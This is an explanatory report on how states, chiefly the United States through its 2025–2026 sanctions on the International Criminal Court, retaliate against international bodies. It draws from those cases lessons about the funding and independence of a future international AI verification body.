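# Great-power retaliation against international bodies, and how an AI body could withstand it

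## What does it mean for a state to punish an international body, and what can it take away?

An international body is an organisation or court that states create, either by treaty or by a decision of an organisation they already belong to. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, and the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. Some international bodies only convene meetings or run programmes, while others investigate and judge. Those that investigate and judge sometimes reach an adverse finding, which is a formal conclusion that a state, or people acting for it, broke a rule.

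A state retaliates against an international body when it penalises the body or its staff for what the body has decided or investigated, or might decide. In the most drastic recent case, the United States put the International Criminal Court as a whole under financial sanctions on 9 October 2026. It had already sanctioned more than a dozen people under the same programme, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

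These episodes matter for any future agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). If an agreement sets limits, somebody has to check that its parties keep to them. In this report, an "AI body" is a possible international body that would do this checking and issue findings. Its hardest cases would concern the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are. They are also the largest contributors to the UN's regular budget, paying 22% and 20% of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). If the AI body's founders copied the UN's scale of dues, more than two-fifths of its core income would come from the two states it most needed to be free to rule against.

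### How an international body is built

Most bodies are created by a treaty that sets out their purpose, their powers, and the terms on which states join and leave. The UN has its Charter, and the Court has the Rome Statute, in force since July 2002. The UN General Assembly can also set up new entities by its own decision, as it did with most of the UN's funds and programmes. The WHO and UNESCO are among 15 specialised agencies, each legally independent, with its own constitution, members and budget. A state can therefore leave the WHO and remain in the UN.

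Member states meet in a governing assembly, which approves the budget and usually fills at least some of the senior posts. At the UN this is the 193-member General Assembly. At the Court it is the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the judges. A permanent secretariat under a chief officer does the daily work. At a court, judges and a prosecutor do this work with their own administration.

No international body has territory of its own, so each has its offices in a host state, a country that has agreed to house it and has accepted duties towards it in a headquarters agreement. The Netherlands hosts the Court, and the United States hosts the UN's headquarters in New York. Because a host's police could otherwise search the building or arrest the staff, states also grant privileges and immunities, which are treaty protections for a body's premises, assets, papers and staff against national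 authorities. But a treaty binds only the states that accepted it, and immunity from the police does not oblige a private bank to keep anyone as a customer.

A body's income comes from assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is the share of the budget that a member is legally bound to pay. UN members set these shares every three years with a formula based mainly on national income. Assessed contributions give a body a regular income for staff and core programmes, according to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing. A voluntary contribution is money that a state or private donor chooses to give, often for a specific purpose. The UN Children's Fund and the World Food Programme rely on voluntary contributions, so their budgets can swing from year to year depending on how much donors give.

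### What a state can take away

The most obvious thing a state can withhold is money. A donor can stop a voluntary contribution without breaking any rule. A member that does not pay its assessed contributions runs up arrears, but the body cannot force it to pay. Usually the strongest penalty is suspending the member's vote. The United States lost its vote at UNESCO this way in 2013, two years after it stopped paying, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO*.

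The damage from losing a member's payments depends on that member's share of the budget and on the body's reserves. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that UNESCO's director-general put the American share of her agency's overall budget at 8% in 2025, compared with as much as 40% at the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency. Reserve cover is the number of months a body can fill a funding gap from its reserves, calculated by dividing the reserves by the monthly gap. If a body spends $120 million a year and loses a member with a 22% share, the gap is $26.4 million a year, or $2.2 million a month, and a reserve of $13.2 million covers it for six months. In the UN's regular budget, only the United States and China can open a gap of that size alone, since Japan, the third-largest payer, has a share of 6.9%. Russia pays less than Japan, so its unpaid dues would do far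 less damage there than American or Chinese ones.

Any member can leave an international body, and when a large contributor leaves, the body loses that state's future dues. A state can also press other countries to leave, even if it isn't a member itself. In July 2026 Human Rights First (2026), an American advocacy group, condemned a State Department campaign that included pressure on countries to withdraw from the Rome Statute, a treaty the United States never ratified.

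A state can also punish a body less openly, by blocking appointments to it. The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom each hold a veto. A Secretary-General who wants a second five-year term therefore has reason to avoid antagonizing any of the five. Where members appoint by consensus, a single state can block an appointment without a formal veto. At the World Trade Organization, the United States blocked new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case.

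A state can also punish the people who work for the institution by barring them from its territory, charging them with crimes or freezing their money. Almost any government can do the first two within its own borders. Russia, for example, opened a criminal case against the Court's prosecutor and judges in 2023, after they sought and issued a warrant for President Putin's arrest. Only the United States can freeze an official's money on another continent.

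The United States does this by designation, which means placing a person or body on a sanctions list. Under the order behind the Court's case, the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025), the Secretary of State picks the targets in consultation with the Treasury and the Attorney General, and need not warn them in advance. The order freezes all their property in the United States or in the hands of any "United States person", and forbids any such person to supply them with funds, goods or services. The term covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of American companies, so an American software firm cannot avoid the ban by serving a listed judge from Dublin. The freeze also applies to companies in which listed people own half or more, as the law firm Willkie (2025) pointed out. Neither the Court's employees nor the spouses and children of listed people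 may enter the country unless the Secretary of State makes an exception.

Under a second clause, the Secretary may also list any foreign person who gives a listed person material, financial or technological support. Penalties threatened against foreigners who deal with a designated person or body are called secondary sanctions. They work because foreign banks need to make dollar payments, most of which pass through banks in the United States. A Dutch bank breaks no Dutch law by keeping a judge's account open, but that account is worth very little to it compared with the ability to make dollar payments. Out of caution, many banks and companies also refuse to provide services that the sanctions allow, which is called over-compliance. China and Russia can freeze assets too, but few officials in The Hague or Geneva keep their savings in yuan or roubles.

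Software is vulnerable in the same way, since so many offices run on American companies' products. DW reported that the Court has replaced Microsoft's office programs with a German open-source alternative. In July 2025 Washington also used the same order against a UN special rapporteur, an independent human rights expert, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*.

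Two legal devices soften a designation. The first is a general licence, a published US Treasury permission for transactions that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. Anyone who meets its terms may rely on it without applying, according to Treasury guidance that the Basel Peace Office quotes. The US government can let the licence lapse. The second device, which states friendly to the target can use, is a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey another state's sanctions. The European Union's blocking statute is Regulation 2271/96.

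A government's choice among these methods depends a good deal on whether it is a member of the body. A member can withhold its dues, use its vote on appointments or give up its seat. The United States, Russia and China are not members of the Court, so they pay it nothing and have no say in electing its judges. A hostile non-member can only put pressure on people, suppliers and member states. An AI body with the great powers as members would be open to both kinds of pressure.

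### Telling retaliation from other quarrels

Governments also leave bodies, refuse to pay and reject rulings for reasons unrelated to a decision against them, such as wanting a different policy. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. They found that these exits were typically strategic and had serious downsides, and that the states leaving often wanted the institution to change. Such a policy exit may be harsh bargaining, but it isn't necessarily punishment for a ruling.

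A state may also leave a body because it objects to waste. The United States cited mismanagement when it left UNESCO in 1984, and it returned in 2003 after UNESCO had reformed its management. Arrears alone are weak evidence of motive, because they often have routine causes. Congress has capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs at 25% since 1994, while the UN currently assesses it at 26.15%. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is about $62 million a year, and over the decades it has built up a debt of more than $1 billion. It would be odd to call that debt retaliation. But Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) puts American peacekeeping arrears at $2.95 billion at the end of September 2026, and the cap explains only part of that. By then the administration had also delayed or halted payments. China still owed about $430 million of that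 year's regular dues in July 2026, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026).

The hardest case to separate from retaliation is a good-faith objection to jurisdiction, a court's legal power to hear a matter. The Court claims power over citizens of non-member states who commit crimes on a member's territory. The United States rejects this claim, and did so before any American had reason to fear a case. It withdrew its signature from the Rome Statute in May 2002, two months before the Court came into being, according to an archived White House summary. A government can sincerely hold that view and argue it in court, in diplomatic notes or by staying out of the treaty. It crosses into retaliation when it freezes a judge's bank account because the judge disagreed, even if its legal objection is sincere.

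Three questions help to sort the cases.

1. Timing: did the cost follow soon after a decision, or after a step towards one?
2. Stated reason: did officials name that decision when they imposed the cost?
3. Reversal: would the measure end if the body took the decision back?

The third question matters most, because a government controls what it says and the timing can be a coincidence. It is also the hardest to answer, and the best evidence is usually a condition that the government has written into a law or a licence. The test will miss some cases. The second question won't identify a state that pays late and gives no reason, whatever its motive, so quiet retaliation is easier to get away with than open retaliation.

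By this test, the American departure from the WHO, completed in January 2026, was partly a policy exit and partly a dispute over money. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025) cites the WHO's handling of COVID-19, a failure to reform, political influence by other members and "unfairly onerous payments". None of these is a finding against the United States, and the WHO had no ruling to reverse.

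The United States stopped funding UNESCO in 2011 after its members voted to admit Palestine, because American law forbids funding UN bodies that do so. That meets all three parts, but the members were deciding who could join and accused nobody of breaking a rule. The State Department's spokesperson explained the withdrawal of July 2025 in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (Bruce, 2025). She again objected to Palestine's admission, but also cited "divisive social and cultural causes" and the UN's development goals, so expelling Palestine would probably not have been enough to keep the United States in.

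Only the Court was punished for something close to an adverse finding. On 15 December 2025 its judges ruled against an Israeli appeal. Three days later the United States sanctioned two of them, and the U.S. State Department's *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (2025) cited their votes. The general licence of October 2026 gives the Court's member states 180 days to show progress on American concerns, so the pressure is conditional, but the condition is wider than any one ruling. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned in August that measures might continue until the Court could no longer target citizens of non-member states, according to Willkie (2026). Dropping the arrest warrants for Israel's leaders would not meet that demand. A warrant records only that judges see reasonable grounds to believe a person committed a crime, so the United States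 was punishing judges at the stage of suspicion, well before any trial.

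## What did US sanctions do to the judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court?

The sanctions on the Court's staff rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American sanctions on foreign governments and terrorist groups. Judge Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington explained how the Act works in *Cali v. Trump* (2026), a dispute over one of the sanctions designations. The president must first find an unusual and extraordinary threat to American security or foreign policy that comes largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. He may then restrict or forbid dealings in property that foreigners own in the United States. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

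### From a declared emergency to a frozen account

President Trump declared such an emergency on 6 February 2025, in Executive Order 14203. He identified the threat as any effort by the Court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a "protected person". The White House defined the term to cover every American, and every citizen or lawful resident of an allied country that has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Allies are NATO members and the states that American law classes as major non-NATO allies, including Israel. Russians and Sudanese are not protected persons, so the Court can pursue them without triggering the order.

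After the Secretary of State chooses a target, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Banks around the world automatically check their customers against that list. Solomy Balungi Bossa, a Ugandan judge, learned within 24 hours that her bank had blocked her American account. She described this to the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups that supports the Court. The Coalition interviewed everyone who had been listed up to that point.

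The owner of frozen property keeps it but can't use it without permission. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, owns a flat in Washington with her husband. *In Trump's war on global justice* (Marshall, Pamuk and colleagues, 2026) puts its value at about $700,000. The couple needed an OFAC licence to maintain or sell the flat. A second licence lets people deal with Albanese in her role as the mother of an American child, which covers things like food, rent and doctors' bills.

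The ban on services does more damage than the freeze, because few of the Court's judges keep much money in the United States. Americans may not provide services to a listed person or accept money or services from one. The Act normally exempts gifts of food, clothing and medicine, but the order removes that exemption. An American who breaks the ban risks up to 20 years in prison. When the first four judges went on the list, OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) gave companies about a month, until 8 July 2025, to wind up their dealings with them. Companies had to pay any money they owed the judges into a blocked account in the United States.

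The visa ban reaches the Court's employees whether or not they have worked on a case about an American or an Israeli.

### Two officials in 2020

The United States had sanctioned Court officials once before, in 2020. On 11 June of that year, Executive Order 13928, *Blocking Property of Certain Persons Associated With the International Criminal Court* (Trump, 2020), declared an emergency over the Court's investigation in Afghanistan, which covered alleged crimes by American soldiers and intelligence officers. On 2 September the administration used the order to sanction Fatou Bensouda, then the chief prosecutor, and Phakiso Mochochoko, who headed her office's division for jurisdiction and cooperation. The administration accused Mochochoko of helping Bensouda.

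The sanctioned officials stayed on the list for seven months. *Termination of Emergency With Respect to the International Criminal Court* (Biden, 2021) revoked the sanctions order on 1 April 2021. Biden still objected to the Court's claim of jurisdiction over Americans, but judged that sanctions were not an "effective or appropriate strategy" for dealing with it.

The 2025 order protects any "United States person", a term that includes companies, whereas the 2020 order that Biden revoked protected only soldiers, officials and others who worked for the government. An investigation of an American arms maker or software firm can now lead to sanctions, even if no soldier or official is involved. This matters for an AI body because its findings would often concern private companies.

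### The rounds since February 2025

The administration added names to the sanctions list a few at a time. The dates and grounds in the table come from Justice Info's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*, and the later count comes from Corder (2026), *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*.

| Date | Who | Connection to the disputed cases | Judges listed so far |
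|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Karim Khan (UK), chief prosecutor | Led the investigations in Palestine and Afghanistan | 0 |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Bossa (Uganda), Ibáñez Carranza (Peru), Alapini-Gansou (Benin), Hohler (Slovenia) | The first two authorised the Afghanistan investigation; the others approved the warrants for Israel's leaders | 4 |
| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese (Italy), UN special rapporteur | Urged the Court to prosecute Israelis and American executives | 4 |
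| 20 August 2025 | Judges Prost (Canada) and Guillou (France); deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan (Fiji) and Niang (Senegal) | Prost voted for the Afghanistan investigation, Guillou for the Israeli warrants; the deputies were running the prosecutor's office | 6 |
| September 2025 | Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights | Gave the Court evidence of alleged Israeli crimes | 6 |
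| 18 December 2025 | Judges Lordkipanidze (Georgia) and Damdin (Mongolia) | Voted to reject an Israeli appeal | 8 |
| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane (Japan), the Court's president; Abdoulaye Seye (Senegal), senior trial lawyer | Rubio accused the Court in general of exceeding its mandate | 9 |

By then, nine of the Court's 18 judges and four people from the prosecutor's office were on the sanctions list. Khan was on it even though he was no longer chief prosecutor. When the US sanctioned the Court itself that October, three of the judges were suing to overturn the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

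The State Department sanctioned Prost in 2025 for a vote she cast in 2020. The prosecutor had already set aside the part of the Afghanistan investigation that concerned Americans in 2021, and Prost told Marshall and colleagues that she knew of no active work on it. She pointed out that sanctions are supposed to change what someone does, and she had nothing left to change. The sanctions against her make more sense as a warning to other judges or as punishment.

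In Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice*, Judge Bossa of Uganda says she suspects the United States listed her before some of her colleagues because her country has less influence. Of the five judges who sat on the Afghanistan appeal, the United States first listed Bossa and the Peruvian judge, but not the Canadian, British and Polish judges. The British and Polish judges had left the Court by 2025, which may explain why they were spared. But Prost, the Canadian, was still serving, and the United States listed her eleven weeks later, which is consistent with Bossa's suspicion but does not prove it.

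Albanese is an unpaid UN expert and does not work for the Court. In the spring of 2025 she wrote to more than a dozen American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Lockheed Martin, to warn that she might name them in a report on Israel's conduct in Gaza and the West Bank. Marshall and colleagues found that at least two of the companies asked the White House for help. Her report, published at the start of July, said that the companies and their executives could face criminal liability, including at the Court. The United States sanctioned her about a week later. The State Department called her accusations "extreme and unfounded", while the UN insisted that she had immunity for her official work.

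A district judge ruled in favour of Albanese's family in May 2026, and OFAC took her off the sanctions list. JURIST reported that OFAC put her back the following week. In June the appeals court let the designation stand while the case continued. Even Judge Katsas, who sided with the government, saw the sanctions as an attempt to influence the Court. He wrote that the order and the designation "seek to deter the criminal prosecution of a sitting Prime Minister of Israel".

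US officials disagreed about how far the sanctions should go. At a State Department meeting in March 2025, some argued for diplomatic pressure and limited penalties on junior staff to get the Court to drop its Gaza and Afghanistan investigations. David Milstein, an adviser to the US ambassador to Israel, wanted to sanction the whole Court. Later that year, a senior official told Reuters that more sanctions would follow unless the Court's member states amended the Rome Statute to rule out investigations of President Trump and his top aides. Only the member states can amend the treaty, so the judges could not have met that demand.

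### What the people on the list lost

Hohler described her own losses to members of the European Parliament in March 2026. Her credit cards stopped working at once, and her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts were gone overnight. A European bank she had used for decades told her the next day that it would close her account. She also found that banks would reject a euro payment between two European banks, with no American involvement, because her name was on it.

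Other judges described similar problems to the Coalition. Lordkipanidze's bank in Georgia closed his account and demanded immediate repayment of his loan, threatening to seize the mortgaged property. Ibáñez Carranza can't send money home to Peru, where she says major business is done in dollars. Khan's British banks froze all his accounts. After he transferred money to his former wife for their children, her bank froze hers too.

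Some of the losses were small and hard to foresee. In the Associated Press article *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, Prost said that Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her and that an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. A friend who sent Hohler a Christmas present through Amazon had his own accounts suspended. Nazhat Shameem Khan said that when a card fails, she can't tell whether the sanctions or a faulty machine is to blame.

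The sanctions affected families beyond the loss of bank transfers. The United States cancelled visas held by some of the judges' children, and Ibáñez Carranza's daughters can no longer attend work conferences there. Albanese received threats after the United States sanctioned her, and her children, aged 12 and 9, no longer play on their own outside their home in Tunisia.

These accounts come almost entirely from the people on the list, often through an organisation that campaigns for the Court. The banks have rarely given their side. Still, accounts from several countries agree closely, and a bank or company could easily deny many of the details if they were false.

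The Palestinian groups suffered most, because a human rights group can't survive long without a bank. According to the Coalition, they and Addameer, a prisoners' rights group that Washington had listed under a separate programme, lost up to 60% of their funding within weeks. YouTube deleted channels with hundreds of videos that the groups regarded as evidence of crimes. Al-Haq could no longer pay its 45 staff, and its American lawyer had to withdraw. Few governments spoke up for the groups, while the judges had the backing of embassies and a large institution.

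The sanctions also slowed cases that the United States did not oppose. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the Court, had to stop work on Darfur, in Sudan, because the sanctions made it a crime for an American to help his boss, Karim Khan. The Treasury gave Iverson a licence after he sued. Oleksandra Matviichuk, who heads a Ukrainian group that won the Nobel Peace Prize, said the sanctions had delayed an expected inquiry into Russian-run prisons. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada's *Attacks against the International Criminal Court* reports that Nazhat Shameem Khan had to brief the Security Council on Darfur by video because the United States refused her a visa.

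### The prosecutor's email

The best-known loss is Karim Khan's email account at the Court, which the Associated Press reported Microsoft had cancelled. Microsoft told reporters in June 2025 that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

Both accounts can be true, because Khan lost his email but the Court kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft cut him off on its own or with the Court's agreement, and the company's wording leaves the question open. The answer may make little practical difference, because an American company could not lawfully keep serving Khan without a licence. The Court had to either remove him as a user or put everyone's service at risk.

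### Why a bank in Europe drops a judge

The order requires some of these losses, while others are over-compliance. Apple, Amazon and PayPal are American companies, so the order binds them in Europe too. It also binds Visa and Mastercard, whose networks carry most European card payments, so a card can stop working even when the bank that issued it would like to keep the customer. But neither the order nor European law forbids a transfer in euros from one European bank to another, so a bank that blocks one is over-complying.

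Banks refuse such transfers because they could lose far more than they earn from the customer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge's account earns a bank €300 a year, and that trouble with the US Treasury would cost it €30 million in fines, lawyers' fees and lost dollar business. The bank should then expect to lose money on the account if the yearly chance of trouble is above one in 100,000, and few compliance officers would be sure that it is lower. Banks have reason to fear such penalties. In 2014 BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for handling payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

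Routine administration also gives banks reasons to refuse payments. Software flags each payment with a listed name on it, and an employee then has to decide whether to approve it. An hour of a specialist's time can cost more than the bank earns from the account in months. Employees may lose their jobs for wrongly approving a payment but usually face no consequences for wrongly refusing one. The EU's blocking statute could change this, but the EU had not applied it to the American order when Hohler spoke.

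A bank that keeps a sanctioned judge as a customer also risks secondary sanctions, because a current account is a service. Human Rights Watch's *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration Over Targeting ICC* (2026) attributes the refusals by non-American banks to the fear of losing access to the American financial system. This looks like ordinary caution from the bank's side, so "over-compliance" may be a slightly unfair term for it, though the term fits the freezing of an ex-wife's account much better.

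The American government benefits a good deal when companies enforce sanctions more strictly than the text requires. It writes a short order and adds a few names, and thousands of companies enforce it at their own expense. If a judge complains that a bank in Ljubljana has closed her account, the government can truthfully answer that it never told the bank to do so.

### Can a court judge people whose country never joined it?

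The United States justifies the sanctions by arguing that the International Criminal Court may not try a state's nationals without that state's consent. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller traces this argument to an old rule that no international tribunal may decide whether a state has kept the law unless that state has agreed to let it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, follows this rule. The United States, Israel, Russia and Myanmar's military rulers extend it to the trial of individuals.

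American officials also argue that their forces would be unusually exposed to prosecution because they serve in so many countries. Weller finds this argument less persuasive after the controversial operations in Iraq in 2003 and in Venezuela and Iran in 2026.

The Court bases its jurisdiction on Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute, which applies if the accused is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The second ground follows ordinary criminal law. France can try an American who kills somebody in Paris without US permission. The Court's supporters argue that if France may try him, it may also hand him to a court that it helped to create. Afghanistan joined the Court in 2003, so the Court has jurisdiction over crimes there, whoever commits them.

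The American argument is weakest when applied to individuals rather than states. The consent rule protects governments from judgment, but it has never exempted a traveller from the courts of the country he is in. The argument is stronger for senior officials, because trying a prime minister over the conduct of a war is, in substance, judging his state. But American governments have applied the principle inconsistently. In 2023 President Biden called the Court's warrant for Vladimir Putin justified, although Russia is not a member and the Court based its jurisdiction on crimes in Ukraine. Order 14203 is also selective, because it protects only Americans and their allies.

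The Court's answer also has gaps. A state can hand over only the powers it has, and in 2014 Afghanistan agreed that only the United States would try American troops there. Under the Oslo accords of the 1990s, Palestinian courts have no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis, and many governments deny that Palestine is a state that could join the Court. The usual reply is that such agreements limit whom local courts may try but leave a country's basic authority over its territory intact. In 2021 the Court's judges accepted jurisdiction over Gaza and the West Bank by two votes to one. The Afghan agreement would not cover every American suspect, because the investigation also included alleged torture at CIA sites in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which are all members of the Court.

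Serving leaders raise a further difficulty, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that one country's courts may not try another's sitting foreign minister. If Belgium can't try another country's serving foreign minister, it is unclear how Belgium and its partners can give a joint court that power. The same judgment allowed for trials before certain international courts, but lawyers still disagree about whether this exception covers leaders of states that never joined the court.

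In a case about Myanmar, the Court's judges went further, reasoning that the 120 founding states could create an institution with legal standing towards every country, as the UN's founders had done in 1945. Weller calls this "somewhat daring", and the founding of the Court was hardly on the scale of the UN Charter. He is more persuaded by the argument that, since any state may already try foreigners for genocide or grave war crimes committed anywhere, a group of states should be able to do so together.

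On balance, the Court has the better argument for jurisdiction over a soldier or intelligence officer accused of torture in a member state. Its jurisdiction over Israel's leaders is less certain, because it also depends on Palestine's status and on whether people in office are immune. An AI body could avoid most of this dispute by ruling only on states that had joined it. The same dispute would arise, however, if it investigated a company from a non-member state for something the company did in a member's data centre.

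## What happened when the United States sanctioned the Court itself?

On 9 October 2026 OFAC added the International Criminal Court to its sanctions list. The entry gives the Court's street address in The Hague and its Dutch VAT number, much like an entry for a trading company. Xinhua reported that Secretary of State Rubio promised to ban dealings with the "rogue court", "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate". Navi Pillay, a former judge of the Court, had won the Nobel Peace Prize earlier that day, according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

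The State Department relied on a clause of Order 14203, so the administration did not need a new executive order, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions' compliance blog. The clause covers foreigners who directly take part in the Court's efforts to investigate or prosecute a protected person without the consent of that person's country. The State Department said it had already used the order against 17 people and groups. The ICC counted 13, because it left out Albanese and the three Palestinian groups, who do not work for it.

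### Why listing the Court differs from listing its judges

Before October, an American company could work for the Court as long as it avoided the listed officials. When the sanctions affected Karim Khan's email account, the Court could lose that one user and keep the service. This is no longer possible because the Court itself, the customer named on every contract, is now on the list.

The ban applies directly to Americans. Because the Court itself is listed, an American translator there now needs a licence to do their job, even if they have never met a listed judge. DAWN (2026), a group that campaigns for democracy in the Arab world and is suing the administration, says the government is claiming the power to jail Americans if they represent a victim, submit evidence or handle the Court's payroll. DAWN has a stake in the dispute, but its examples follow from the ban, which covers any service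 to a listed person or body.

Foreign companies are exposed too. The 1977 Act makes it an offence to cause someone else's violation, so a Dutch bank that sends a dollar payment for the Court through New York may be liable for the American bank's breach. Foreign suppliers also risk secondary sanctions, even if they work only in euros. Until October, a caterer or landlord in The Hague could avoid that risk by not dealing with the dozen or so sanctioned people, but now any contract with the Court carries it.

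Sanctions can also affect insurance, because commercial policies commonly release the insurer from paying a claim if the payment would expose it to sanctions. The Court might therefore keep its policy but be refused payment after a fire or a staff member's operation. Paying in euros won't solve everything either, because the Court's investigators work in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, where people use dollars for most large purchases.

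Even members' dues are affected, because a government that pays its share is giving funds to a listed body. Washington seems very unlikely to freeze the German treasury's assets over this, but Germany's dues have to pass through banks, and a bank can refuse the payment whether or not Germany is at risk.

OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the notice that announced the designation, also suggests how far enforcement reaches. It reports that Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a freight forwarder, agreed to pay $175,015 for ten apparent violations. Among other things, Pegasus had helped import a machine supplied by a listed company and had taken six months to answer a subpoena fully. OFAC classed the conduct as "non-egregious". A small supplier to the Court would notice a penalty of that size, even though a large bank barely would.

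### Four licences and one deadline

OFAC issued four general licences, numbered 13 to 16, together with the designation. Licence 13, which covers "certain transactions" with the Court, matters most. It allows people to maintain or wind down their dealings with the Court until 7 April 2027, according to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026).

The word "maintain" distinguishes it from OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), which gave people who dealt with President Akane or the trial lawyer Abdoulaye Seye only 30 days to wind down those dealings. The Court got 180 days, and its partners may keep dealing with it during that time. But the permission covers only the minimum of dealings that the Court needs to keep working, according to a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo relayed in 中国侨网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026).

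Licence 14 covers certain transactions in telecommunications and enterprise software, such as the programs organisations use for email, documents and accounts. This is surprisingly generous, since cutting off software would have been the quickest way to cripple the Court. One plausible commercial reason is that if Microsoft had to shut down an entire court in Europe, every European government would have a strong argument for buying its software elsewhere.

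Licence 15 permits pension payments. The Court's staff belong to the UN's joint pension fund, which has its main office in New York, so a freeze on payments could have hurt retired clerks and interpreters who never worked on a disputed case. Licence 16 permits some transactions related to certain detainees. People in the Court's custody depend on it for food, medical care and usually a lawyer, and some have no connection to the American complaint.

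According to Xinhua, the 180-day limit applies only to Licence 13, and the other three licences are exemptions. If so, the Court will still have working phones and software after 7 April, and its pensioners will still receive their money. But the Treasury can withdraw those permissions at any time.

Without Licence 13, nearly everything else that involves an American would become illegal. American employees would have to stop work or apply for individual licences. American insurers, consultants and card companies would have to drop the Court, and so would their branches in Europe. American lawyers could still provide certain legal services under a standing permission in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations*. OFAC's usual permission of this type covers advice on American law and representation in American courts, but not representation of a victim in The Hague.

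van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, writes that the sanctions are "due to take effect on April 7". That is a fair account of when the Court would feel their full force, but the ban has been law since October. Banks don't have to wait for April before they leave, and a cautious one has good reason to leave early, while the licence still protects the last payments. DAWN warned in October that European banks were moving closer to abandoning the Court each day. By the end of November, Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, was describing the Court as "in survival mode".

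### What Washington wants in return

The State Department wants "meaningful progress on diplomatic and legal resolutions" before the 180 days run out. But officials have described the American concerns in importantly different ways.

The narrowest demand concerns Americans only. Rubio said on 9 October that Trump would never allow the Court to prosecute them, and that the campaign to dismantle it would continue "until Americans are threatened no longer". Kyodo reported that Washington may have asked for an exception that guarantees this. Rubio's broader demand in August, on behalf of all non-member states, would also protect Israelis, and Russians accused of crimes in Ukraine. Van den Berg reports a further demand, for limits on the Court's power to investigate political or military leaders. If that applied to all leaders, it would exclude the people an international court is most needed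 for, since national courts can usually deal with low-ranking soldiers.

Only the member states could grant any of this, by amending the Rome Statute, and they can't do so by April. An amendment on jurisdiction needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly if there is no consensus, and then ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of 125. It takes effect a year after the 110th ratification, so even if all 110 had ratified on the day of the designation, it would have come into force six months too late. "Progress" must therefore mean something short of a finished amendment, and Washington alone decides whether there has been enough of it.

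A quicker route is Article 16 of the Statute, which lets the UN Security Council suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. In 2002 the United States used its power over UN peacekeeping missions to get the Council to grant a one-year exemption to peacekeepers from states outside the Court, which the Council renewed once. Individual members of the Court could also sign agreements not to hand Americans over to it, as many did in the 2000s. Neither step would satisfy a demand that the Court be permanently unable to pursue non-members' citizens.

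An American court could also remove the legal basis for the Court's designation by striking down Order 14203. MLex reported that the three judges who are suing want it to strike down both the order and their own listings.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, eleven days before the Court's members met, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace" that set out shared aims of overhauling the UN and keeping the Court in check, according to AFP's *China, US, Russia issue 'Declaration toward Peace' after first summit* (2026). The declaration also covers other subjects, including the supply of refined petroleum products, according to The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026).

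The leaders of Russia, China and the United States declared that the immunity of heads of state is beyond dispute and that abuses by the Court "and similar structures" are unacceptable, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия, Китай и США выступили с совместным заявлением о МУС* (2026). The phrase "similar structures" may refer to the special tribunal on Russia's aggression that Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create in 2025. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* (2026) reported that Trump would propose ways to protect American sovereignty from the Court.

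In effect, the three presidents asked the Court to exempt people like themselves. Putin has the most to gain, because the Court has had a warrant out for his arrest since 2023 (Meduza, *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction.’*, 2026). Xi faces no warrant, but China has opposed the Court's jurisdiction over non-members since voting against the Rome Statute in 1998. The declaration is a clear change for the United States, since Biden had called the warrant for Putin justified.

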